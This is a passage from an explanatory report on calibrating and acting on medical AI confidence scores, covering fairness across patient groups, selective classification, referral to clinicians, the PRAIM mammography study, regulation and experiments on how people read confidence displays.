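Lu and colleagues then gave each skin type its own threshold. At the 90% target, this narrowed the gap only from 2.6 to 2.4 points and increased the differences in list length from 3.5 conditions to 9.7. Types 1 and 6 got the longest lists. They point out that type 6 made up only about 4% of the collection. A longer list fairly reflects the network's uncertainty about dark skin, but it helps those patients less. More photographs of type 6 skin might shorten the lists, which a new threshold can't do without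 lowering coverage.

*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) uses a much larger model, Google's Derm Foundation, which turns a skin photograph into a list of numbers. The researchers trained small classifiers on those numbers. They used one collection of images from mostly white patients and another from patients at the ASAN Medical Centre, whom the study describes as Asian. Overall coverage was very close to the 80% target in both collections.

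For the first collection, Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that the right diagnosis was among the two most probable ones in the set 80% to 100% of the time, for every diagnosis, both sexes and all three age bands. In the Asian collection, the range was about 70% to 90%. They present this as a way to measure fairness, but it is limited evidence of whether the tool is fair. The two collections contain different diseases, eight in one and twelve in the other, so the lower range may have nothing to do with ethnicity. The study gives no coverage figures by age or sex. Each collection also had its own classifier and held-back images, so the results don't show what would happen if a clinic in Asia used thresholds set using images from mostly white patients.

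In Dutta and colleagues' study of sepsis prediction, the AUROC varied more with how ill patients were than with their ethnic group. It was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for white patients, but it was 0.92 for patients sent home from the emergency department and only 0.75 for those admitted. The overall AUROC of 0.89 is high largely because 68% of visits ended with the patient going home, and the model could easily distinguish these patients from those with sepsis. A ward doctor who relied on the overall figure would therefore expect too much of the score for admitted patients. None of these figures measures calibration.

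### Answering only when confident

A common safeguard, called selective classification, is to let a tool answer only when its confidence is above a threshold and leave the other cases to a doctor. This usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that it can also widen the gaps in accuracy between groups.

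One of their five tests was detecting pleural effusion in 156,848 chest X-rays. Doctors often treat an effusion with a chest tube, which shows up on the X-ray, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does worst on patients who have an effusion but no tube or other device, and nobody may have noticed their effusion yet. The seventy-year-old man who has just arrived short of breath would be in this group.

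An invented example shows how a confidence threshold can make this worse. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have an effusion and no device, and the model is right about 40 of them. It is right about 810 of the other 900. The hospital now keeps only the confident answers:

| Group | Right, all answers | Right, confident answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, no device | 40 of 100 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Everyone else | 810 of 900 (90%) | 679 of 700 (97%) |
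| All patients | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 694 of 750 (93%) |

Accuracy rises by eight points overall but falls by ten in the group that needs the tool most. The model gave high confidence scores to many of its wrong answers about that group because it treated the missing tube as good evidence that there was no fluid.

In the real X-ray test, average accuracy rose as the model answered fewer cases, while accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. In a test on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell steadily. Even where every group gained, the gains were uneven. When a language model answered only half its cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

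Jones and colleagues also proved when a higher confidence threshold reduces a group's accuracy. Their proof treats the confidence of each right answer as a positive number and that of each wrong answer as a negative number. If these numbers form a symmetrical bell curve within a group, a higher threshold increases the group's accuracy when the model is right about more than half of its members, and reduces it when the model is right about fewer than half. The proof also covers some other symmetrical shapes, but the X-ray results were lopsided, which may be why accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

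They tried to fix this by training the model to do as well as possible on its worst group. Higher thresholds then helped every group, though a small gap remained for the X-rays. This kind of training requires the developer to know which group each training patient belongs to. A hospital that buys a finished tool can't train it this way, but it can measure accuracy by group before it sets a threshold.

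### Checking the tool on local patients

A hospital can find most of these problems by comparing the tool's scores with its own recent cases. The safest way to begin is with a silent trial, like the one at Mass General Brigham, in which the software stores its scores but shows them to nobody. The hospital has to choose its definition of the disease beforehand, because the number of sepsis cases at Mass General Brigham varied by a factor of 2.5 depending only on the definition.

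The statistician then makes a reliability table for all patients and another for each important group, such as older patients, people with darker skin and, for effusions, patients without a chest tube. If a group has only 25 flags at 90%, chance alone can move the observed share of correct flags by about 12 points either way. A hospital with few patients in a group may have to pool cases with other hospitals or accept that it can't tell whether the score holds for that group.

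If the scores are wrong in a consistent way, Platt scaling or isotonic regression can correct them, and the hospital can check the correction on a second set of local cases. If the scores are wrong for only one group, that group needs its own correction, which the software can apply only if it has data on who belongs to the group. If the tool cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones in that group, no correction will help, and the hospital should stop using it for those patients.

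Checks need to be repeated because patients, treatments and equipment keep changing. Abroshan and colleagues cite a study in which a model's performance had deteriorated as early as a year after hospitals began using it. Kelly proposes checking every year and whenever the vendor updates the model or the patients change. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each week of their trial and found no decline, but the trial lasted less than six months, which is too short to show much about later years.

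Monitoring is slow when the tool gives few high scores. If a hospital checks ten flags scored at 90% each month, it needs ten months to collect 100, and even then it can reliably detect only a drop in accuracy to about 80% or lower. Some outcomes take much longer to monitor. To check a prediction of five-year survival after breast cancer, a hospital must use patients diagnosed at least five years ago, whose treatment may be out of date.

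The prediction can also change the outcome. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 60%, and 60 of them would deteriorate without treatment. The score triggers an alert, a doctor sees each patient, and treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 60, so only 30 deteriorate. The records now make the score look twice as high as it should be. If the hospital lowers it to 30% to match the records, the alerts may stop, and similar patients may not get the treatment that would have kept them well.

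An alert can also make its own prediction look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt both orders, which makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case. The researchers found that sepsis rates stayed the same after the new model arrived, which is some reassurance. They would have preferred to test both versions without showing clinicians the alerts, but the hospitals already relied on them for patient care.

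A silent trial avoids both distortions, but a hospital can run one only before it starts using the tool. Afterwards, the hospital could withhold the score for a random sample of patients and compare the results, if its ethics committee agreed. It could also look separately at patients for whom doctors took no action, although the doctors may have had good reasons not to act.

### Who has to check, and what sellers must disclose

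Neither the emergency physician, from her screen, nor her patient can do any of this. Kelly proposes that the vendor produce the evidence and that the health system's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it. If calibration has clearly worsened since the tool went into use, they look for the cause, recalibrate or retrain the tool, or suspend it. The proposal is a professional agreement and does not settle who is legally liable. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that, in practice, health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without any internal validation.

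In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI tools that count as medical devices. Its guidance is not binding. A draft from January 2025 recommends that a device's labelling describe its known limitations and its performance, including in important groups of patients. Manufacturers that want to update a model without a new application each time can submit a change control plan. According to Kelly, the plan should set out the planned changes, the tests and the acceptable results. Using the device on a new kind of patient may still require a new application.

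Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required makers of certified health record software to let users see certain facts about the predictive tools they supply, such as the intended use and how the developer tested validity and fairness. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which issued the rule, proposed removing these "model card" requirements in December 2025, so a buyer should check whether they still apply.

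The text of the EU's AI Act goes further. Article 13 requires the seller of a high-risk system to provide instructions that state its accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give its performance for particular groups and information that helps users interpret the output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. Neither article mentions calibration, so a seller could report an AUROC without saying whether predictions made with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time.

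Those duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Until then, a European hospital may have to get much of this information through its purchase contract, and so may an American one if the ONC requirements go. Someone without training in machine learning can put these questions to a seller:

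- Does a score of 80 mean an 80% chance of the disease? If so, by which definition of the disease, and within what period?
- Where and when did you last check this, and how common was the disease among those patients?
- Can we see the reliability table for each group of patients, with the number of cases in every row?
- How does the tool perform on patients whom nobody has diagnosed or treated yet?
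- Can we run it silently first and export every score, including the low ones that it normally hides?
- Will you tell us before you change the model, and who pays for the new check?
- What result would make you advise us to switch it off?

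## Turning a score into a decision: act, test further or refer

Suppose a hospital has checked its X-ray tool and found that 90 of every 100 effusions scored at 90% are real. The physician still has to decide what to do for her patient, and the right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would cause.

### How the harms set the threshold

Say a tool gives a patient a probability p of having a disease, and the doctor can either order another test or send him home. Sending him home is a miss if he has the disease, with harm M. Testing him is a false alarm if he doesn't, with harm F. Over many patients with the same score, sending them home does p × M of harm per patient and testing them does (1 − p) × F. Testing is the better choice when

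p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should order the test when the chance of disease is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose the tool prints "no disease, 85% confident". The patient has a 15% chance of disease, so the doctor should order the test even though the tool is probably right. If each false alarm does one unit of harm, then for 100 such patients, sending everyone home does 15 × 9 = 135 units and testing everyone does 85.

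Every cut-off implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. hChestXR counts any score above 50 as positive, which would make sense for a calibrated score if the two were equally bad. A display limit of 15%, like the one a hospital used with Lunit's software, would suit doctors who think a miss is between five and six times as bad as a false alarm. The right ratio also varies between patients, because the next test may harm a frail patient more.

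Doctors often have more than two options. Here are some invented harms for the man with the possible effusion:

| | Effusion | No effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| CT scan first | 1 | 1 |
| Drain at once | 0 | 5 |

With these numbers, the physician should do nothing below 10%, order a scan between 10% and 80%, and drain above 80%. At 90%, draining at once does 0.5 units of harm on average and scanning does 1. But if the tool is overconfident and the true probability is 70% when it reports 90%, draining does 1.5 units and she should scan first. Overconfidence changes the decision here because the reported and true probabilities are on opposite sides of the 80% threshold. If the tool reported 50% and the true probability were 30%, she would still order the scan.

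The confidence score needed to trust a prediction depends on the decision being made. A score of 85% may be enough for deciding which X-ray a radiologist reads first but far too low for ruling out a disease that could kill the patient overnight.

### Choosing an action from a list of diagnoses

These calculations need a probability for each diagnosis, but a prediction set only lists the diagnoses. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, work out how to choose an action using only the list and its coverage. An earlier rule, by Kiyani and colleagues, is to choose the action whose worst result across the listed diagnoses is least bad. That rule leaves out diagnoses that aren't on the list, which is dangerous if missing one of them would be disastrous.

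Wang and Dobriban give each action a worst-case harm:

worst harm on the list + α × (worst harm off the list − worst harm on the list)

Here α is the share of lists that may miss the true diagnosis, and the second part counts only when it is positive. The formula uses the worst case that the coverage allows, in which the true diagnosis is the most harmful one on the list with probability 1 − α and the most harmful one off it with probability α. The best action is the one with the lowest total.

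They tested the idea on chest X-rays with four diagnoses and four actions. This is their high-stakes table of harms:

| True diagnosis | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 100 | 0 | 70 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 90 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

If a patient's list contains only "normal" and coverage is 90%, "no action" scores 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. "More tests" scores 6, because no diagnosis off the list would make its score worse. The rule therefore selects "more tests", whereas Kiyani and colleagues' rule selects "no action". With 95% coverage, the score for "no action" drops to 5 and both rules select it. They also agree in a milder version of the table, where ignoring pneumonia scores 10 instead of 100.

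In the high-stakes test, Wang and Dobriban's full method, which also accounts for the harms when building the lists, almost never left a sick patient without action. Kiyani and colleagues' method led to much more harm on average when α was large. With the milder harms, Wang and Dobriban's method still left fewer sick patients without action, but its average harm was slightly higher.

A third approach was to calibrate the probabilities and choose the action with the least expected harm, as in the effusion example. It had the lowest average harm with both tables, though only marginally with the high-stakes one. But with the milder table it left sick patients without action far more often, so the choice of approach depends on whether a hospital cares more about reducing average harm or avoiding the worst mistakes.

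The proof behind the new rule assumes coverage for each kind of patient, which is generally impossible to guarantee. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge this and rely on the experiments to show that the rule works with ordinary coverage. Somebody also has to fill in the table of harms, and the decision depends heavily on those entries, as the case of the patient with only "normal" on his list shows.

### Answering some cases and referring the rest

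Few doctors will do this arithmetic during a shift. The alternative is selective classification, in which the system applies the threshold itself and refers uncertain cases. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argue that medical AI needs an "I don't know" output, just as doctors ask a colleague about an unusual case. They would still show the doctor the prediction in referred cases.

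One way to choose the cut-off is to assign penalties to wrong answers and referrals. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer 0 and a referral c, the system should answer whenever its chance of being wrong is below c. If the penalty for a referral is a tenth of that for an error, the cut-off is 90% confidence. Another way is to set a target, such as 95% accuracy on the answered cases, and find the cut-off that achieves it.

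Researchers plot accuracy against the share of cases answered to see what a cut-off would achieve. The 200 effusion flags in the reliability table give three points on such a curve. If the tool answers every case, it is right in 149 of 200 (74.5%). If it answers only those scored at 75% or more, it is right in 127 of 160 (79%). If it answers only those at 95%, it is right in 85 of 100 (85%). Many papers call the share answered "coverage", a different measure from the coverage of a prediction set.

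Like the AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the scores, so an overconfident tool can still have an excellent curve. If the scores do not distinguish correct from incorrect predictions at all, the curve is flat and referring the low-scoring cases does not improve accuracy on the rest.

In *MedJev*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy rises steeply with their model's confidence. The model takes one or more medical images, a question and a list of possible answers, and assigns each answer a probability. It was right on 62.33% of 36,286 test items overall and on 92.67% of the 14.4% it was most confident about. Using this cut-off would mean answering about 5,200 items, getting roughly 380 of them wrong, and referring the other 31,000, so a clinic would save very little of its doctors' time.

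It is also a weak guide to what would happen with patients. The test items include 33,430 multiple-choice questions about figures from the biomedical literature, such as which bones appear in an image of an ankle. Zhang and colleagues suggest referring the uncertain cases to a clinician, but no clinician answered them in the study, so the combined accuracy of model and clinician is unknown.

The curve also counts every error equally, though a patient would much rather have a harmless mole called melanoma than have a melanoma missed. On 1,512 photographs of skin lesions, the model missed 25 of 171 melanomas and called about a quarter of the harmless moles melanoma.

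### Breast screening in Germany

The largest test on real patients is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the German screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it at a conference with a head radiologist and recall the woman for more tests if the suspicion remains.

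The software, Vara MG, computes scores from 0 to 1 for how suspicious the images are, but radiologists see only the result of two cut-offs. The software tags the least suspicious examinations, about 60% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" shows an alert and marks the suspicious area if the radiologist has judged the images unsuspicious. The remaining examinations get no tag and no alert.

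The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used the software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

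The safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists changed their decision after 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The other 337 recalled women had further tests but no cancer diagnosis. Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues need two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of the women in these cases had cancer.

With the software, radiologists found 1.4 cases per 1,000 women of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer confined to the milk ducts, compared with 0.8 without it. Some of these cases would never have become dangerous, so some women may have had treatment they didn't need.

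Radiologists still read the examinations tagged "normal". They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 such examinations in the AI group, and another 25 in the control group, where the software ran without showing its results. If the software had reported these examinations by itself, those 45 women would have been told their results were normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that full automation would reduce the reading work by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, with a detection rate still 16.7% higher than without AI. The programme and most of the women screened would benefit, but the few whose cancers the software missed would be harmed.

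PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and some used it to read those it labelled "normal", then switched to their old viewer for the rest. This left more cancers in the control group, so the researchers changed their analysis plan to adjust for the software's prediction and for which radiologists read the images. Their checks found no sign of remaining bias, but a randomised trial would be stronger evidence, particularly because the study team included staff from Vara.

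The "normal" tag may also influence the radiologist. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those with no tag or alert. Tagged images are probably easier to read, but Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias.

### Referring cases to whoever does better

A fixed cut-off doesn't account for how accurate the person who receives the referred case is. Suppose that, of 100 past cases scored at around 70%, the tool got 70 right and radiologists got 80 right. Referring such cases to radiologists would improve the results, but it would make them worse if radiologists had got only 65 right.

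Deferral methods use this comparison to decide who should handle each new case. One such method, CoDoC, uses an AI tool's confidence scores to combine the strengths of the tool and the radiologist, according to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*.

The same work describes a similar system for grading liver scarring on CT scans. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early scarring. The combined system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by between 73.7% and 92.0%. Its AUROC, adapted for ordered stages, was 0.92 on patients from the original source and 0.86 and 0.87 on two outside groups. When the model handles a case alone and gets it wrong, there is no radiologist's reading to correct the error.

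*Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2019) tested the simpler approach for pneumonia. The model diagnosed the cases where its confidence was high, which were more than half, and a group of radiologists diagnosed the rest together. This was more accurate than either the model or the radiologists alone.

### Automated reports of normal chest X-rays

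Some developers want to let software sign off the X-rays it is most confident are normal. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews the case for this in the UK, where an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. In studies where cut-offs were chosen for safety, software flagged over 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones.

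Given 1,000 X-rays, half of them normal, such software would correctly report between 140 and 335 as normal and pass at least 660 to a radiologist. It would also report up to five abnormal ones as normal. The errors harm those patients, whose doctors have little reason to look again. Radiologists miss abnormalities too, so Nash and colleagues propose that the software should at least meet the professional standard for human reporting.

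Even a correct report can mislead if it doesn't account for the rest of the case. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan despite a normal X-ray.

UK rules currently prohibit automated reporting because a human operator must sign every report. In Europe, Oxipit has a CE mark, which allows it to sell software that reports X-rays with no abnormality. Nobody has settled who is liable for a mistake. Instructions for existing tools usually make the health professional responsible, which is hard to apply when no professional has seen the image. In one survey, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

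### Hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong

A system can also hide a prediction that would probably mislead the doctor. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, called an auditor, to identify predictions that were likely to be wrong or very uncertain, and then hid them. They wanted to know whether this would help patient groups for whom the main model works badly or deprive them of useful predictions.

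Researchers used emergency department records from Nashville and Boston to predict which patients would die or need intensive care within 24 hours, and which would return within 30 days. They measured fairness by the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates between groups defined by race, age and sex.

When the main model was better than the clinicians, showing only the predictions that passed the audit gave better results than the clinicians alone, without reducing fairness. When the clinicians were better than the model, their own decisions were about as fair as the combination or fairer, so an auditor can't make a weak model worth using.

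No clinician saw these predictions. Brown and colleagues took the clinicians' original decisions from the records and simulated how they would react. The simulated clinician only ever followed predictions that were worse than the clinician's own assessment. These were always followed for patients who were elderly, had a severe complaint, took several medicines or had at least five chronic conditions, and 20% of the time for everyone else. Real doctors may react differently, especially to a missing prediction, which they could mistake for good news. Brown and colleagues say that hiding predictions in practice would require more research on how it affects trust and decisions.

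### Problems with referral

The main attraction of referral is that the user doesn't have to judge a number. It also avoids some of the problems that arise when people and AI work on the same case. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* pooled recent experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A system that handles the threshold itself also depends less on how people respond to scores they can see.

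The most serious objection is that a simple cut-off accepts every wrong answer whose uncertainty is low enough, a problem that Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trust-informed Decision-Making Through An Uncertainty-Aware Stacked Neural Networks Framework*. These confident errors can also be concentrated in one group of patients, as Jones and colleagues found with effusions.

Gharoun and colleagues therefore train a second model on chest X-rays to attach a "do not trust me" flag to predictions. It learns to approve only those that were both confident and correct. This could catch confident errors that resemble earlier ones. However, both models learn from the same images, and the first model probably makes fewer and different mistakes on these than it will on new patients. Brown and colleagues raise the same concern about their auditors.

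Referral also changes the work of the people who receive the cases. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who no longer see the easy normal X-rays may tire faster and make more errors, and may gradually lose their sense of what normal looks like. Trainees would have fewer chances to learn it. A hospital could therefore overestimate the benefit of referral if it relies on radiologists' accuracy on an ordinary mix of cases. Nash and colleagues suggest mixing some normal X-rays back into the worklist.

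Finally, choosing a cut-off involves a value judgement that the user never sees. In PRAIM, the cut-offs were set to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%, which are targets for workload rather than harm. Radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 5,800 of the women tagged "normal", but the risk is presumably higher than this average for a woman just below the cut-off. Patients and doctors, as well as engineers, should help decide whether that risk is low enough to skip a human reading, but the tag doesn't show them whether anyone has made that decision.

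The right threshold for acting on a score can also change when the cases change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service. The 9,266 new cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold.

Once software reports normal images by itself, a hospital loses the usual comparison between two readers. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software classified as normal. The sample would have to be large. If 1 in 100 of those reports were wrong, a radiologist who checked 100 of them would have a 37% chance of finding no errors.

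## How people read a score, and whether they notice when it is too high

If a system doesn't apply a cut-off itself, someone has to look at the score and decide what to do. Most experiments on how people do this recruit members of the public for tasks such as guessing incomes or solving puzzles, where researchers know the right answers and can easily find participants online. A wrong answer in these tasks harms nobody, so the results are a better guide to how people read scores in general than to what a physician would do in an emergency department.

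### Guessing incomes with a calibrated score

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment in which 72 people guessed whether Americans from the 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases, participants did 40 more in which they made their own guess, saw some information from a model, and then chose either their own answer or the model's. They earned five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one.

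Half of the participants saw a confidence score worded as a frequency, for example that the model was correct 8 times out of 10 on similar people. Zhang and colleagues had checked that the model's scores matched outcomes. They also drew equal numbers of cases from each ten-point band between 50% and 100%, so the average score was about 75%, and the model was right in 75% of cases.

The study measured trust by how often participants took the model's answer over their own, which this report calls reliance. Without a score, participants relied on the model about equally often whether it was nearly certain or close to guessing. With a score, they relied on it more often when the score was above 80% and slightly less often when it was below 60%. The same was true of participants who never saw its answer and had to decide from the score alone whether to hand the case over to the model. So even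 without much instruction, people treat a higher score as a reason to rely on the model more.

However, their final answers were no more accurate. The participants' own guesses were right 65% of the time and were less accurate than the model's at every level of confidence, including the lowest. When a low score led participants to keep their own answer, they were usually choosing a weak guess over the model's slightly better one.

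High scores could not help much either, because people already agreed with the model in most of those cases. Suppose the model scores 100 cases at 90% and a participant disagrees with it on 15 of them, where the model is right in 12 and she is right in 3. If she switches to the model's answer in half of the disagreements, she gets 7.5 of the 15 right on average. If seeing the score leads her to switch in 80% of them, she gets 10.2 right, a gain of fewer than three right answers in 100 cases.

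Someone who is no more accurate than the model at any score does best by accepting every prediction, so she doesn't need the score. A score becomes useful when she has information that the model lacks and her own answer is therefore better in some low-scoring cases. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by removing marital status from the model and telling participants that they had an extra fact. This made no clear difference, but removing marital status had only lowered the model's accuracy on test data from 84% to 83%, so the extra fact was of little use.

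The experiment had only 36 people with the score and 36 without it, so it could easily have missed an improvement of a few points. It is better evidence that people respond to scores than that scores never improve decisions.

### Following a model because it shows its uncertainty

People can also respond to the presence of an uncertainty display, whatever it shows. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 95 people to estimate the rents of apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants estimated each rent from the floor area and number of bedrooms, saw a model's prediction, and then estimated again.

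One group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw a curve showing how likely each rent was, according to the model. The curve was narrow for one group (a standard deviation of $80), wide for another ($250), lopsided for a third and two-peaked for a fourth.

People who saw a curve moved closer to the model's prediction than people who saw none, whatever the curve's shape or width. McGrath and colleagues conclude that displaying uncertainty is an effective way to persuade people to agree with a model. A sensible reader would follow the model most closely when the curve is narrow, and would be especially careful when it has two peaks, because the rent is then probably near one peak or the other and the prediction lies in the dip between them. They give the example of a car that will sell for either $17,000 or $23,000, where an average of $20,000 is a poor guide to the price.

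The experiment doesn't show whether participants were wrong to agree with the model. The researchers drew the curves by hand instead of calculating them from the model, and they paid bonuses for estimates close to the model's prediction, which stood in for the true rent. Participants also got no feedback on these estimates, so they couldn't learn whether a wide curve meant larger errors. Still, a seller who wants people to accept a product's predictions has a reason to add a display of uncertainty, even an uninformative one.

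### Labels that were always right or always wrong

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from good confidence labels. Its 184 participants each solved 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers. They first answered alone, then saw a suggestion from what they believed was an AI system and could change their answer. Each suggestion had a label in Italian describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The researchers had scripted the suggestions, and 10 of the 20 were right.

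In eight puzzles, the label was "calibrated", and accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and the final answer. In seven, it was "miscalibrated", and accuracy rose by 2 points, which could be due to chance. The other five puzzles had the middle label.

These results need careful reading because of how Fregosi and colleagues define calibration. They call a label calibrated if the system was highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong, and miscalibrated if it was highly confident and wrong or slightly confident and right. But even a calibrated system makes some confident mistakes, and this definition would count each of them as miscalibrated.

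The "calibrated" labels discriminated perfectly between correct and incorrect suggestions, which no real system does. Anyone who knew how they worked could have followed every "highly confident" suggestion and rejected every "slightly confident" one without error. The "miscalibrated" labels were exactly reversed, so the experiment compares two extremes.

A comparison with uninformative labels would be fairer. If someone attached "highly" and "slightly" at random to suggestions that are right half the time, about half of the labels would be correct. If the two results still held for these labels, the average gain would be about 11 points, halfway between 20 and 2. Perfect labels would then add about 9 points more than random ones, and the other 11 would come from the advice itself.

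The labels of a real calibrated system fall somewhere in between. Suppose it marks ten puzzles "high" and gets eight right, and marks ten "low" and gets two right. Sixteen of the 20 labels then correctly indicate whether its answer is right, and the same calculation gives a gain of about 16 points. This is only a rough guide because the two kinds of label appeared on different puzzles. Everyone also did the same puzzles in the same order, a limitation Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the gap may come from the puzzles' difficulty.

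Fregosi and colleagues calculated an index for people who began with a wrong answer and then received a right suggestion. A value above 1 means that they kept their wrong answer more often than they accepted the right one. The index was 0.53 for "highly confident" suggestions and 5.96 for "slightly confident" ones, so people usually rejected right suggestions that were labelled "slightly confident". A second index covers people who began with the right answer and received a wrong suggestion, where a value above 1 would mean that they gave in more often than they resisted. It was 0.14 for "slightly confident" suggestions and 0.46 for "highly confident" ones. Wrong suggestions therefore misled people more often when they were labelled "highly confident", but people who had already solved the puzzle usually resisted them.

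Participants also rated how useful each suggestion was, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.48 when the label showed high confidence and 1.87 when it showed low confidence. Whether the label was right made much less difference (2.21 when it was, 2.09 when it wasn't). If a company asked users how helpful they found the system, their ratings would therefore mostly reflect the confidence levels it displayed.

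### Whether people notice a score that is too high

In the puzzle experiment, the "highly" and "slightly" labels pointed the right way in 8 of 15 cases, so participants had no consistent pattern to learn. Another design keeps the error constant for each participant, for example by making every participant's system overconfident by the same amount.

Researchers varied an AI system's confidence scores in a study of 126 people, who had to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People alone got about 65% right, and the system got 70% right. Its confidence scores averaged 80% for one group, 70% for another and 60% for the third, so they were too high on average for the first group and too low for the third. Participants judged ten practice photographs and then 30 more, without being told any of the answers.

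Participants tended to assume that the scores were accurate and had difficulty noticing when they were wrong. Those with the overconfident system accepted more of its wrong answers than those with the calibrated system, and those with the underconfident system rejected more of its right answers. Both groups gained less accuracy from the advice than the calibrated group did. Since every group saw a score, the experiment doesn't show whether a calibrated score is better than none.

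People would probably not have noticed that the scores were too high. Without the correct answers, they could only compare the system's predictions with their own guesses, which were wrong about a third of the time. Even with the answers, ten practice cases are far too few to reveal overconfidence. If a system's scores average 80%, it should get eight of the ten right. An overconfident system might get seven, but chance alone often produces a difference that small.

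A second experiment gave another 126 people much more help. The researchers told them at the start whether their system was overconfident, calibrated or underconfident, and explained what that meant. They also revealed the answer after each practice photograph. Most people now recognised the problem, and those with the overconfident system accepted fewer of its wrong answers than people in the first experiment had. But they also passed up its right answers more often (80% of the time, up from 73%). Their accuracy improved by 8 percentage points over their unaided answers, about the same as without the warning. People with the calibrated system gained 12.5 points.

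Participants who distrusted the score also tended to distrust the predictions, although the system was right as often as before. It was still right slightly more often than they were, so subtracting ten points from every score would have been a better response. The warning gave people a reason to doubt the system but no corrected score to use instead.

An overconfident AI system may also affect how sure users are of themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards the confidence an AI system displays. If so, an overconfident system could weaken a user's own doubt, which is one of the few warnings she has if she gets no feedback.

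### Learning from fifty immediate answers

Li and Steyvers (2026) got a far more encouraging result in *Learning to Trust*. Their 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI system's statement of which colour had the most dots and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. They judged whether the system was right. There were equal numbers of dots of each colour, so the score was the only useful information. Participants learnt after every trial whether their judgement was correct, and earned a cent each time it was.

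Each participant worked with one of four versions of the system, which was right half the time. In the standard version, the scores were high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The overconfident version had higher scores throughout, and the underconfident version had lower ones. The last version reversed the scale, so a high score meant the system was probably wrong.

| Version | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
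|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

At first, people using the overconfident system accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end, they accepted 19%, and they were as accurate as people using the standard version.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula:

log-odds that the system is right, as the person sees it = b + w × log-odds of the printed score

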